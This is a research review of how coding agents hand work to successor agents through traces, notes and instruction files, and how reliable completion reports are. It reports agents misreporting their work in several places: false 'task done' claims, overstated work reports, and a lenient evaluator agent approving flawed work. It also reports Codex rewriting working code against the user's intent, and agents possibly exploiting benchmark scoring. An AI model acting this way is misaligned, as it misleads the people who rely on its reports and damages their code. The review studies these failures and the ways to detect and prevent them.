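Progress files and trackers take effort to write and read. Testing whether they are worth the effort requires giving the same half-finished work to the same kind of successor agent with and without the record. *Handoff Debt*, by KC and Budathoki, makes that comparison. The title refers to the effort a successor spends rediscovering what its predecessor knew.

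### Interrupting an agent on purpose

KC and Budathoki took 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent has to fix a real issue from an open-source project and hidden tests check the fix. They used tasks from the difficulty groups between 15 minutes and four hours. A predecessor started on each task, and they interrupted it at up to three moments:

- after its first edit to the source code (75 interruption points)
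- after the first test, build or similar check that followed an edit (75 points)
- after the first edit that followed a failed check (31 points, because many runs never got that far)

At each of these 181 points, they froze the repository and ran a successor on it four times, always with the original task description. In one run the successor got nothing else. In another it also got the raw trace, which is the predecessor's log of commands, edits and results up to that moment. In a third it got a free-form summary instead of the trace, and in the fourth it got structured notes with fixed fields, such as the files changed, the latest test result, the remaining uncertainty and a recommended next step.

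The predecessor was Qwen3.6-27B, and the successors were Qwen3.6-27B itself, Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2 24B. All three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each successor did 724 runs. An "agent event" in the results is one action by the model or one result from a tool.

| Successor | Record received | Tasks solved | Median agent events | Median prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
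| Qwen | None | 46.4% | 99 | 1.63M |
| Qwen | Raw trace | 52.5% | 41 | 811k |
| Qwen | Summary notes | 51.4% | 53 | 602k |
| Qwen | Structured notes | 50.8% | 55 | 660k |
| Gemma | None | 42.5% | 49 | 738k |
| Gemma | Raw trace | 49.2% | 21 | 300k |
| Gemma | Summary notes | 44.2% | 33 | 319k |
| Gemma | Structured notes | 43.6% | 39 | 317k |
| Devstral | None | 34.3% | 175 | 3.94M |
| Devstral | Raw trace | 49.2% | 73 | 1.66M |
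| Devstral | Summary notes | 43.6% | 123 | 2.30M |
| Devstral | Structured notes | 44.8% | 125 | 2.30M |

Every kind of record saved work, cutting median events by 20 to 59% and prompt tokens by 42 to 63%. The savings look smaller when each run is compared with its matched run. For Gemma with structured notes, the 95% confidence interval for the saving is 1 to 18%, so the saving could be trivial.

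The effect on how many tasks get solved is less certain. Qwen with structured notes solved 15 tasks that it failed without them, but it also failed 7 that it solved without them, a split that could easily be due to chance. The gains from either kind of notes were statistically significant only for Devstral. The raw trace gave significant gains for all three successors, but KC and Budathoki didn't correct for making nine comparisons, and the results for Qwen and Gemma would not be significant after a strict correction.

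Even for Devstral, a large part of the benefit was that it stopped damaging finished work. At 61 of the 181 points, the predecessor had already fixed the issue, and the successor only had to leave the fix intact. Devstral did so 77% of the time without a record and 98% of the time with summary notes, which accounts for 13 of the 17 additional tasks it solved with those notes. At the 110 points where the work was unfinished and nothing was broken, the notes raised its success rate only from 13.6% to 16.4%. In the online shop, an agent without notes might find a working refund function, fail to recognize that it is finished, and rewrite it.

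### How a long trace can save tokens

The raw trace made the first prompt much longer, with a median of 87,000 characters against about 7,000 without a record and 10,000 with notes. It still reduced the total because the model rereads the conversation at every step. If the first prompt has P tokens, each step adds g tokens, and the model is called n times, the total is roughly

$$T = nP + g\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

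A trace makes P larger and n smaller, and the second term shrinks with roughly the square of n. With round numbers close to Qwen's, a run that starts at 2,000 tokens and adds 1,250 per step uses about 1.6 million tokens over 50 calls. A run that starts at 22,000 tokens and grows at the same rate uses about 680,000 over 20 calls. The trace reduces total token use if it saves the successor enough steps to offset the larger P.

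Qwen took more steps with notes than with the trace but used fewer tokens in total. These totals exclude the tokens used to write the notes, which required a model to read the event log. A trace from a run of many hours may not fit into the context window.

When space is that short, the harness has to choose what to keep. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) compared two options of equal length: the last part of the conversation word for word, and a structured account of facts, commitments, past actions and remaining work. Six models took over from the same recorded histories. Across 300 tasks based on real repositories, all six were better at identifying the relevant code with the structured account. This is to be expected, because in 217 of those tasks the path of a relevant file had come up earlier in the conversation but was missing from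 the last part.

In another 739 tasks, the models had to continue the work without losing earlier decisions or repeating finished actions. Five of the six models scored higher on average with the structured account. Kimi K2's average fell from 82.8 to 79.5 out of 100, although it met every requirement in more of the tasks. All six did better with the complete history than with the structured account. The tasks were synthetic, and Li and colleagues kept only those that depended on the history, so the benchmark probably overstates the gain on ordinary coding tasks.

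### After a failed test

In *Handoff Debt*, agents without a record needed the most events when they took over after a failed test. Qwen needed a median of 122, compared with 101 after a first edit, and Devstral needed 191. Having a record also increased the number of solved tasks most after a failed test, for both models. Devstral solved 6 of these 31 tasks without a record and 12 with either the raw trace or summary notes.

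The reason is that a failed test produces information that the files don't contain. Suppose the predecessor in the shop tries a partial refund, gets an error about a one-cent rounding difference, and changes how the module rounds. The successor sees an odd rounding line but can't tell which test failed, what the error was, or that nobody has run the test since, so it has to repeat the experiment.

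*AgentBaton* (2026) provides similar evidence. It examined cases in which a small model failed after taking over early from a stronger one but succeeded after taking over later. By the later point, the stronger model had typically produced something that ran, received feedback from tests or other checks, and narrowed the remaining work. It had also done more of the work by then, so these cases don't show how much the feedback helped apart from the extra progress.

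### When notes made things worse

Gemma did slightly worse with notes on unfinished work. It solved 19 of the 110 tasks without a record, 17 with summary notes and 18 with structured ones. Those differences are too small to mean much by themselves, but KC and Budathoki also read individual runs and found ways a record can fail. Some notes covered the overall story but left out the exact test command or a warning that mattered for the next edit. Some successors trusted their predecessor's interpretation without rechecking the code and continued with an unproductive approach. Successors given raw traces sometimes spent effort sorting old dead ends from useful evidence.

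No format was best on every task. In one task from the pytest project, Qwen succeeded with the raw trace and with summary notes but failed with structured notes, which didn't make clear whether the tests passed. In a task from the Sphinx project, only the structured notes led to a solution. These identified the bug and the relevant test, and described what was uncertain about the predecessor's partial fix.

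These failures occurred even though every prompt included an instruction to treat handoff details as "historical notes from the previous agent, not ground truth" and to verify important claims. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a harness presents the same notes as fact. It also doesn't show the effect of outdated notes, because the successor got the repository exactly as the predecessor had left it.

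KC and Budathoki used one harness and ran most combinations only once, but they repeated 40 interruption points three times each with Qwen, and the savings remained. They also tried all three models as predecessors, and the raw trace reduced the median number of events in all nine pairings. But the models had only 24 to 31 billion parameters, well below the strongest commercial models. Results with small models also vary. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) found no measurable difference in a paired test when a small Gemma 4 coding agent got a reminder of its last finding.

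### When the predecessor is weaker than the successor

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models in 58,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. The study paired a cheap model with a more capable one from the same company: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. One model started the task and the other took over partway through. The second model received the files as they stood, along with the whole conversation, a summary, or no history.

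When the stronger model took over, it did better without the history. Opus solved 69.2% of the tasks with Haiku's full conversation and 72.4% with only the edited files. Sol solved 67.5% with Luna's full conversation and 79.7% with only the edited files. With summaries, the results fell in between. When the weaker model took over, it did better with the history. Haiku solved 65.6% with Opus's conversation and 60.9% without it, and Luna solved 81.0% with Sol's conversation and 75.4% without it.

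So a complete, recent and accurate record can still hurt the next agent's work, because it also passes on the predecessor's way of seeing the problem. Ganz and colleagues suggest that a stronger model may become anchored to the weaker one's mistakes. The code can have the same effect. Opus solved 79.2% of the same tasks when it worked alone from the start, almost seven points more than when it inherited Haiku's edits without the conversation. Discarding Haiku's work and restarting with Opus also cost less than continuing from the full conversation, at $0.90 per task against $1.61, including the money already spent on Haiku.

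This probably explains part of the pattern in *Handoff Debt*, where Devstral had the lowest success rate without a record and gained the most from Qwen's record. If the shop owner starts task 3 with a cheap model and switches to a better one when the first gets stuck, she should consider giving the better model the task and the repository but not the cheap model's conversation. But this choice looks safer on SWE-bench than it is, because the benchmark's task descriptions contain the requirements. If she mentioned the old orders only in the conversation, the better model won't see the decision about them.

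### Instruction files

Instruction files such as AGENTS.md don't record how far the current task has got, and their value is also in dispute.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 300 established tasks and 138 new ones from less popular repositories. Files that the agents generated made no significant difference to the success rate but raised the cost by 20% on the first set and 23% on the second. Files written by the projects' developers did better than generated ones. They raised the success rate by 2.4% over having no file, though that difference could be chance, and they also made runs more expensive.

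The files changed how the agents worked. Agents used `uv`, a Python tool, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains much of the extra cost. But the files' overviews of the repository didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to requirements that an agent wouldn't find elsewhere in the repository.

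Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, got a more favorable result. They had Codex recreate 124 small pull requests from 10 repositories with and without an AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median run took 70 seconds instead of 99, and the median number of output tokens fell by 17%. They inspected 50 tasks to make sure that the agent had made a serious attempt, but didn't test whether the code was correct, so some of the time saved could have come from skipping necessary checks. The runs also lasted only a minute or two, so the result may not apply to jobs that last for hours.

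In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tried to resolve the disagreement with 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex. Instruction files again had no measurable effect on correctness, but the experiment was too small to rule out a difference of several points. Khatri proposes that the earlier studies disagree because tasks that are borderline for one agent are too easy or too hard for another. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex and found higher costs. The two studies also used tasks of different sizes and measured different things.

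In the failures Khatri examined, agents that narrowly missed usually understood the project well enough but made an implementation mistake that no description of the repository would have prevented. The files did help in one project, whose AGENTS.md warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. This result comes from only five tasks, but it is easy to believe that the warning saved the agent from having to discover how slow the suite was by running it on each task.

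### One failure in sixty runs

The evidence for checkpoints is thinner. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites a comparison of 60 runs in which the only invalid result came from a system that couldn't save and resume its work. The comparison is from *ADEMA* (Zhou and Chan, 2026), which describes a system where several models work together on long reports and some code. Zhou and Chan tested the full system, a single model, and three versions of the system that each lacked one component. Each of the five setups did 12 runs, three of which involved an interruption.

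One of the three interrupted runs without checkpoints failed. The other two succeeded, as did all 12 in the other four configurations. A single failure occurring at random among the 15 interrupted runs would have a one-in-five chance of being in the group without checkpoints. Jarmak says the result doesn't establish a general failure rate or compare ways of recovering.

### What the successor can't find out

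In most of these experiments, a successor without a record could still work out what it needed from the code and the task description. Having a record mainly saved the successor that work. Whether a record also helps the successor solve more tasks is less certain, and depends on who wrote the record and who reads it.

The benefit is much clearer when the information isn't in the repository. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a project with two login modules that looked equally suitable. The team had approved one, but the code didn't show which. Without a note from the earlier session, agents called it a tie and guessed, and all of them repeated the mistake of choosing the unapproved module, while none did with the note. This held for both a leading model and the smaller Claude Haiku, though with only five trials in a project made for the purpose.

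*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) reports a similar pattern across seven models. When a needed fact was missing, agents often invented it and carried on. However, a stale convention file did more harm than having no file. In the shop, a note about partial refunds would save a capable agent perhaps an hour, but the owner's decision about old orders may not be in the code at all, so if the notes have room for only one, the decision should go in.

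## Why do agents follow a record that the code contradicts?

In most of the experiments so far, the record was accurate when the successor read it. In a working project, people and agents keep changing the code after somebody has described it, and often nobody updates the description. The instruction file is the best-studied case, because the harness loads it into every session even if nobody has checked it recently.

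### How common stale instruction files are

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran a checker designed for README files on 612 instruction files from 356 public repositories. The checker finds anything in the text that looks like the name of a function, file, script or constant, then searches for each name in the source code, both at the commit that first added the instruction file and in the current version. It counts a reference as stale if the name was there originally but is gone now. The checker found at least one stale reference in 82 repositories (23.0%). One CLAUDE.md still named a function that somebody had apparently renamed while rewriting the user interface.

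The 23.0% figure makes the problem sound worse than it was in most of these projects. The typical affected repository had one stale reference, and only 1.27% of all references that the checker could verify were stale. One of the researchers inspected 50 flagged references and found that 32 were in fact stale, 12 were false alarms and 6 were unclear. But the checker misses references added in a later edit, and it can't determine whether a rule such as "use `print` for progress messages" still matches the code. Treude and Baltes treat the 23.0% as a sign that such checks are feasible, not as a precise estimate.

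*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that 73.8% of AI configuration files in company repositories never changed after the first commit. Only 217 of the 441 repositories it started with contained a file that its classifier accepted as AI configuration. The histories covered about 14 months, so some files may have been only weeks old at the end. An unchanged file can also still be correct, since "run the tests before you commit" may remain good advice for years. The figure shows that teams rarely revisit these files, but not how many are wrong.

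Active teams have this problem too. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes a case at the software company Supabase. For 13 days after the company moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building user interfaces, a file in the repository still listed version 18 and instructed agents to avoid the newer patterns. In OpenAI's own Codex repository, an AGENTS.md file instructed agents for 24 days to update a document that no longer existed.

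### What agents do when the file and the code disagree

To test whether agents follow an instruction file or the existing code when the two disagree, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with working code, a passing test suite, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. Each feature required four or five choices on which the file and the code disagreed. The file might specify `print`, which writes text to the screen, while every module used `logging`, Python's system for recording messages. There were 16 kinds of disagreement, and each occurred in both directions, so a general preference for `logging` couldn't explain the results. The feature requests didn't mention conventions.

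Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each did every project four times, for 320 runs in total. In two of the four, the agent had an added rule about which source takes precedence.

Without the rule, 90.1% of the choices followed the file, 4.2% followed the code, and the rest matched neither. Claude Code followed the file less consistently than Codex CLI, and less than half the time on questions about money and configuration.

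Claude Code pointed out the conflict in its final reply in 79 of its 80 runs without the rule, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. In one reply, it listed four modules whose conventions "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code needed correcting rather than the file.

Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of its 80 replies. In 20 runs it also rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from 9 files. Xu and Wu restored the original test files before running them, so that an agent couldn't pass by editing the tests. The tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one project, AGENTS.md specified string constants, so Codex replaced a set of named values called `Column` with plain strings, and the original tests could no longer import `Column`.

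The added rule was one sentence in the user's instruction file, which applies to all their projects. It required the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when the documentation and the code disagree, and to point out each inconsistency in its final reply. With this sentence, 91.4% of choices followed the code. Both agents reported conflicts in every run, and neither rewrote existing code. The tests passed in every run, compared with 89.4% of runs without the sentence.

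### How a description becomes an order

Xu and Wu explain the result in three steps:

1. **Somebody words a description of the code as a command.** "Use `print()` for progress messages" records how the code looked on the day of writing. When the team switches to `logging`, the description becomes false, but the line still reads as an order.
2. **The harness delivers the file and the code in different ways.** Claude Code and Codex CLI both put the instruction file in a user message. Claude Code also tells the model that these instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior". The existing code reaches the model only when the agent opens a source file, and then it arrives as tool output.
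3. **The model ranks one above the other.** The instruction hierarchy puts user messages ahead of tool output, so the outdated line has priority over the code it once described.

There are good reasons for each step. Teams want agents to follow their conventions, and the low rank of tool output protects agents against prompt injection. But the hierarchy is meant to determine who may give the agent orders. In these projects, agents seem to have also used it to decide a question of fact, which convention the project uses now.

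On this account, the added sentence works because it is an instruction too. The agent then has to choose between two instructions, and only the added one covers disagreements between documentation and code. Being in the user's own file wouldn't be enough to give it priority. According to Anthropic, user-level rules and project rules don't override each other in Claude Code, and Claude may follow either when they conflict.

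Claude Code's emphatic wording doesn't seem necessary to make an agent follow the file. Codex CLI adds no such wording, and it followed the file in 93.9% of its choices, compared with 86.4% for Claude Code.

### What the experiment doesn't settle

The runs show that these two agents usually follow a conflicting instruction file, that Claude Code does so even when it has noticed the conflict, and that one sentence can reverse the choice. They don't establish that the instruction hierarchy is the cause, because an agent that obeys its user would probably obey that sentence whatever had made it prefer the file. Xu and Wu didn't run the more direct test of delivering the same stale text as a user message in some runs and as tool output in others. They call their results "consistent with" their explanation when reporting them, but elsewhere they say that they trace the behavior to the instruction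 hierarchy, which is a firmer claim than these runs support.

The agents may also have interpreted the file sensibly. If a file specifies `print` while the code uses `logging`, the file may be out of date, or the team may have adopted a new convention and not converted the old modules yet, in which case it would want new code to follow the file. The feature requests did not indicate which was true.

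For that team, the one-sentence rule would do harm. If the owner of the online shop begins task 1 by writing in CLAUDE.md that all payment calls must go through one module, while most of the code still calls the old library directly, an agent given Xu and Wu's sentence might copy the direct calls. The experiment measured the rule's benefit but not this harm, because the file was the outdated source by design in all 40 projects.

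An earlier experiment in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* further complicates the explanation. Agents were given a written standard alongside working code that violated it. In 39 trials across two harnesses, they followed the standard on every contested decision, even when the standard required the worse practice and the code used the better one.

The standard in that experiment was called STYLE.md, a file that Claude Code doesn't load automatically, and the tasks apparently told the agent to reread it. If so, the model received the standard as tool output, just as it did the code, and still followed the standard over the code every time. The instruction to reread the standard may have given it some of the user's authority. The study doesn't show whether authority, the form of the text or the order of reading made the difference.

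Agents can also prefer an old record that nobody told them to follow. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models use simple calendar, to-do and mail services, and changed one detail of a service between two similar tasks. In one case, an agent scheduled a meeting by listing the participants in a field called `attendees`, which the service then renamed `guests`. The tool definition for the next task listed the new name. The service still accepted calls with the old name, but ignored the participants.

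Agents new to the task succeeded at least 88% of the time when the documentation was complete. Agents that had learned the old version succeeded only 49% of the time, even when they could see the change in the tool definition. They tended to repeat their earlier call, and at most 6% searched the documentation first. In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent reported that the task was done.

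The instruction hierarchy gives an agent no obvious reason to follow its own earlier call over the current tool definition. The agents seem to have skipped checking simply because they already had an answer. They failed in the same way when the old usage came from a memory file or a retrieved note. These were office tasks, not programming, but the result matters for progress files, which an agent often opens with a tool. Even if the entry "task 3 done" has no more authority than the code, the next agent may accept it because that is easier than checking.

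### When a stale line costs a detour

Following a stale line doesn't always damage the code. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three real lines from active open-source projects. Each line named a path that had been correct until somebody moved the code:

- **A test command** in pyflow, a tool for analyzing Python code. It pointed to a folder whose tests had moved in July 2026.
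- **A procedure** in aghub, a project written in Rust. It told agents to add certain code in a folder that no longer existed.
- **A code location** in cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models. It named a file whose contents had moved.

Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both running in Claude Code, fixed 22 bugs in these projects over 732 runs, with the line left stale, corrected or removed. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

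| Instruction | Line left stale | Line corrected | Line removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Agents used a stale line when their task led them to it. Every pyflow fix needed a test run, so nearly every agent tried the documented command. In aghub, agents went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report gave only the general area of the fault, and in 16 of 40 when it named the function. None of the cog bugs required the file that the stale line named, so that case is weak evidence about stale code locations in general.

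The pyflow command's failure was easy to miss. The old folder was gone, so the command ran no tests and returned an error. But the agents had passed its output through a program such as `tail`, which displays only the last lines, and the shell reported that program's success instead of the test command's failure. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale line, the first check after the fix ran no tests. An agent that stopped there could have written "tests pass" in its progress file.

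Of the 133 runs that used an old path, 130 later reached the current one, after a median of two more calls. Agents fixed nearly every bug, whichever version of the line they had. Sonnet used about two more tool calls per run with the stale test command than with the corrected one (7.8 against 5.8), but Mehtiyev and colleagues call that comparison exploratory, and the difference isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. They couldn't detect a difference in effort for the other two lines, or for Haiku on the test command.

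No agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs, and none suggested correcting the stale line. Agents used an old path in 133 runs but mentioned the problem in their final reply in only 21 of them. The task was to fix a bug, so leaving the documentation alone was reasonable, but the next agent would load the same line and could take the same detour. Developers had missed these lines too. In cog, the stale line was still there after 13 later edits to its file.

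### When it damages the code

An agent can recover from a stale path because a command fails or a search comes back empty. A stale convention usually produces no such signal. If an outdated file tells the agent to store money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce small rounding errors, the new code may run and even pass its tests, and the mistake then stays in the project after the session ends.

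*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* measured this kind of damage on ten conventions, including how to store money and whether timestamps include a time zone. The existing code followed the better practice throughout, and only the written standard varied. Agents made 3,385 scored decisions:

| Written standard | Decisions that used the better form |
|---|---|
| Agreed with the code | 100% |
| None | 33% |
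| Asked for the worse form | 0% |

A wrong standard was therefore worse than no standard. The 33% result also suggests that agents don't reliably copy good practice from existing code, even when no instruction contradicts it. Xu and Wu didn't test agents without an instruction file, so they couldn't measure how much of the file's advantage came from this weakness.

Deleting a stale convention would have improved the code in this experiment, but Mehtiyev's results show that correcting it is better when somebody knows the right answer. Removing the stale pyflow test command saved Sonnet no tool calls over leaving it in, because the agent had to find a working command itself. In aghub, some agents guessed the old folder from the structure of the code even though no instruction mentioned it.

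Deleting whole instruction files would be riskier. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues studied open-source projects whose first AI tool was a coding agent. After adoption, code complexity rose by about 27% in projects with AI configuration files and 53% in those without. The files may not have caused the difference, since teams that write them may also be more careful in other ways.

In the shop, the next agent would probably waste a few tool calls on an outdated path to the refund tests, as long as it noticed that no tests had run. An outdated rule about storing amounts could make refunds wrong by a cent. The line "task 3 done" is more like the outdated rule, because the agent can start task 4 without seeing an error even though partial refunds still use the old library.

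### When a file changes after the agent has read it

Information can also go stale within a single session. When an agent reads a file, its context window keeps a copy of the text, which doesn't change if somebody edits the file later. In an example from Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, an agent reads in a configuration file that a shop offers free shipping on orders of 100 or more. An edit the agent doesn't see then lowers the threshold to 50. When a user asks whether an order of 60 qualifies, the agent answers no.

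They define staleness precisely. Let $o_i$ be what the agent saw when it read a resource $R$ at step $i$, and let $C_j$ be the contents of its context at a later step $j$. Then

$$\text{stale}(o_i,j) \iff o_i \in C_j\ \text{ and }\ o_i \neq \text{read}_j(R)$$

The old reading is stale if the agent still has it in context and would get a different result by reading the same resource again. Harmless changes count too, so if somebody corrects a typo in a comment, the agent's copy of the file is stale, although its answer about shipping may still be right.

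Liu, Fang and Qian adapted 40 tasks from a question-answering benchmark to test how often stale readings lead to wrong answers. They put false information in the source documents, waited until the agent had read it, and then restored the original text. The agent could still search and reread the files. Three models each answered all 40 questions correctly when the documents contained the original text throughout. When the text changed during the task, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 correctly, GLM 5.2 answered 15, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 24.

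A notice that a file had changed raised those scores to 26, 23 and 31. The notice helped GLM mainly when it prompted the model to reread the file. GLM was right in 17 of the 18 tasks where it reread the file, but in only 6 of the other 22.

Liu and colleagues got better results by changing the agent's context. Their system, Concord, tracks which file each reading came from. When it detects a small change to a file, it updates the text in the context, and after a larger change it removes the old text and makes the agent reread the file. With Concord, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly. But the prototype detects only edits made through one particular tool, so it would miss changes a developer makes in her own text editor.

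Corrections made to an instruction file during a session can also take effect late. According to Anthropic, Claude Code doesn't reread CLAUDE.md from disk on every turn. It picks up an edit when the user compacts the conversation with `/compact`, opens the file through `/memory`, or starts a new session. If the shop owner corrects an outdated rule while an agent is working, the agent may keep following the old version.

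Concord also doesn't correct summaries, plans or decisions that the agent based on an old reading. Suppose the agent had written "orders under 100 pay for shipping" in its progress file before the threshold changed. Concord could update the threshold in the agent's context, but the note would still be wrong when the agent read it in the next session.

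## When can a task marked as done be believed?

"Done" has more influence than any other entry in a task record, because it unblocks the tasks that were waiting and leads the next session not to recheck the completed task.

A wrong "done" does limited damage while a developer is watching. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined cases in which a developer challenged an agent's report and the agent admitted that a claim was wrong or unsupported. Resolving a case took a median of three more turns from the developer and under six minutes of recorded agent time. In the online shop, the next reader of "task 3 done" is another agent, which may not challenge it.

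### Three meanings of "done"

For the refund task, a single status could stand for any of these statements:

1. The agent says that it finished.
2. A particular check passed on a particular commit.
3. Refunds work now, in the current code, the way the owner wants.

Agents' own reports are often wrong in some respect. In a separate sample of 435 work reports from real sessions, Yang and colleagues found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the agent's records supported. The reports averaged nearly six checkable claims each. Among 339 claims from the challenged reports, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

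Asking the agent to check again doesn't always help. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked for an item-by-item recheck of one task. The agent reported that all 10 parts were complete and working, but the developer then hit an error because the database lacked a column.

Agents seem more reliable when they admit that work is unfinished. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents built and improved other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports of completion but none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure.

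A passed check can also stop being good evidence that a task is done. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) kept retesting requirements after they had passed, as agents worked on later requests, and 11.4% of them later failed. *FeatureArc* (2026), which extends a feature in stages, likewise found that passing the tests for the last extension doesn't show that the whole feature works in the final code.

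### A separate agent to judge the work

Anthropic's engineers found that agents tend to praise their own work, most clearly in design but also in tasks with verifiable results. In *Harness design for long-running application development*, Rajasekaran (2026) describes how the company responded by dividing a build among three agents. A planner writes the specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator tries out the running app in a browser and tests its server and database.

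In the first version, the generator and evaluator agreed on a "sprint contract" before each piece of work. It set out what the generator would build and how the evaluator would test it, with 27 criteria for a level editor alone. The evaluator then graded the result, and if any score fell below its minimum, the generator had to fix the problems.

Separating the evaluator from the generator wasn't enough, because the evaluator was also a language model and tended to grade generously. In early runs, it found real problems, dismissed them as unimportant, and approved the work. Rajasekaran spent several rounds reading the evaluator's logs and adjusting its prompt, but found this far easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

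In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 was asked to build a program for making retro video games. A single agent took 20 minutes and cost about $9, while the full harness took six hours and cost about $200, according to besthub.dev's *From Code Writing to Continuous Development*, a summary of the post. The single agent's app looked plausible, but its game characters didn't respond to input. The harness produced a playable game with some faults, including a wall the player couldn't get past.

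*Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, another summary, describes a bug the evaluator caught. The app had a command for reordering animation frames, but the server treated the word "reorder" in the request as a frame number. An agent could easily have marked that feature as done after seeing the command in the code.

In a later test with Opus 4.6, the harness built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator, which by then tested only at the end of the build, found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. Anthropic considers an evaluator worth its cost only when a task is beyond what the model can do reliably alone.

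These are single runs judged by the person who designed the harness. In the comparison, the harness also had a planner and over 20 times the budget, so the result doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed. But in both builds the generator checked its own work before handing it over, so the evaluator's findings show what self-checking missed.

### A completion report as a claim

Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, makes this separation a rule for the task record. An agent's report that it finished is only a claim. The task is complete when an independent verifier compares the evidence with the task's stated definition of done and accepts it. For a task $\tau$ with evidence $E_\tau$ and definition of done $D_\tau$, the rule at time $t$ is

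$$\text{complete}_t(\tau) \iff \text{verify}(E_\tau, D_\tau \mid A_t, F_t)=\text{accept}$$

where $A_t$ is the set of rules in force and $F_t$ the set of accepted facts. Since both can change, a task can stop being complete without anybody touching the work.

Each attempt produces a completion receipt, which records the evidence and whether the verifier accepted it. A failed receipt stays in the history, and a successful retry adds a new one. When a requirement changes, the system follows the recorded dependencies and reopens only the affected tasks. If the shop owner decides that refunds over 500 euros need her approval, the refund task and any finished work that depends on it reopen, but the task for charging cards keeps its receipt.

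Salas tested a system called MATRIX on an invented process for approving a supplier, with six obligations. Each test ran three times with Phi-4, a small language model. In the first test, one obligation, a data-processing agreement, was reported complete without the required evidence. A comparison workflow closed the case in all three runs, even though the model had reviewed its plan beforehand, while MATRIX blocked the closure each time. In a second test, MATRIX requested the missing evidence, kept the failed receipt, and closed the case after a valid retry.

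In a third test, a privacy rule changed after the work was finished. Both MATRIX and the comparison workflow brought the work up to date. MATRIX repeated only the affected task in each run, for a total of 3, while the comparison workflow had no record of dependencies and repeated all six, for a total of 18.

Most of this follows from the test setup, in which Salas designed the comparison workflow to accept completion claims and specified for MATRIX which rule had changed. The results show that the mechanism works as intended, but not how often it would help in real projects. If a dependency were missing, for example, MATRIX could leave an outdated task closed.

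Salas used a fixed rule to check whether 30 sets of documents, prepared by separate agents, were complete. The rule rejected all 23 incomplete sets, but it also rejected all 7 complete ones. A verifier can enforce its definition of done perfectly and still reject finished work because the definition is wrong.

### Blocking the next step

The system in *StateM* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts checks between the phases of a job. It reads a runbook, a file that lists phases such as planning, execution and review, the permitted moves between them, and the checks for leaving each one. For each run, it also stores the current phase, check results and references to evidence files. All of this is outside the model, so the agent can look up its phase and unresolved checks after compaction or a restart.

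To move to another phase, the agent uses a command called `goto`. StateM then takes these steps:

1. It confirms that the runbook allows the move.
2. It runs the checks for leaving the current phase.
3. It saves progress.
4. It tests any conditions attached to the move itself.
5. It records the new phase, provided that every required step so far has succeeded.
6. It loads the instructions for the new phase.

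If a required check fails, the agent does not advance and can see what it still has to fix. If the agent tries to end the session early, StateM can also return the unmet obligations and prompt it to continue.

How well StateM protects against a false report of "done" depends on the kind of check. A command that StateM runs itself can provide independent evidence, and a runbook can also require a person's decision. A review by another model is less certain, and a checklist that the agent fills in is a self-report. The paper's sample runbook relies heavily on checklists. To leave the execution phase, the agent only has to confirm that "Tests or verification were run", and an agent that wrongly reports "done" could wrongly confirm that too.

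Qin and colleagues tested StateM on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five attempts at each. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 424 of 445 attempts (95.3%) with StateM, compared with a published 84.9% in ordinary Codex. The submission was still under review in August 2026. Reviewers had flagged nine attempts because the agent might have exploited the scoring, and counting all nine as failures would lower the result to 93.3%.

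A much cheaper model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, improved from 82.7% to 88.1%. Its final evaluation cost $15.20, after $37.02 spent on adapting the runbook.

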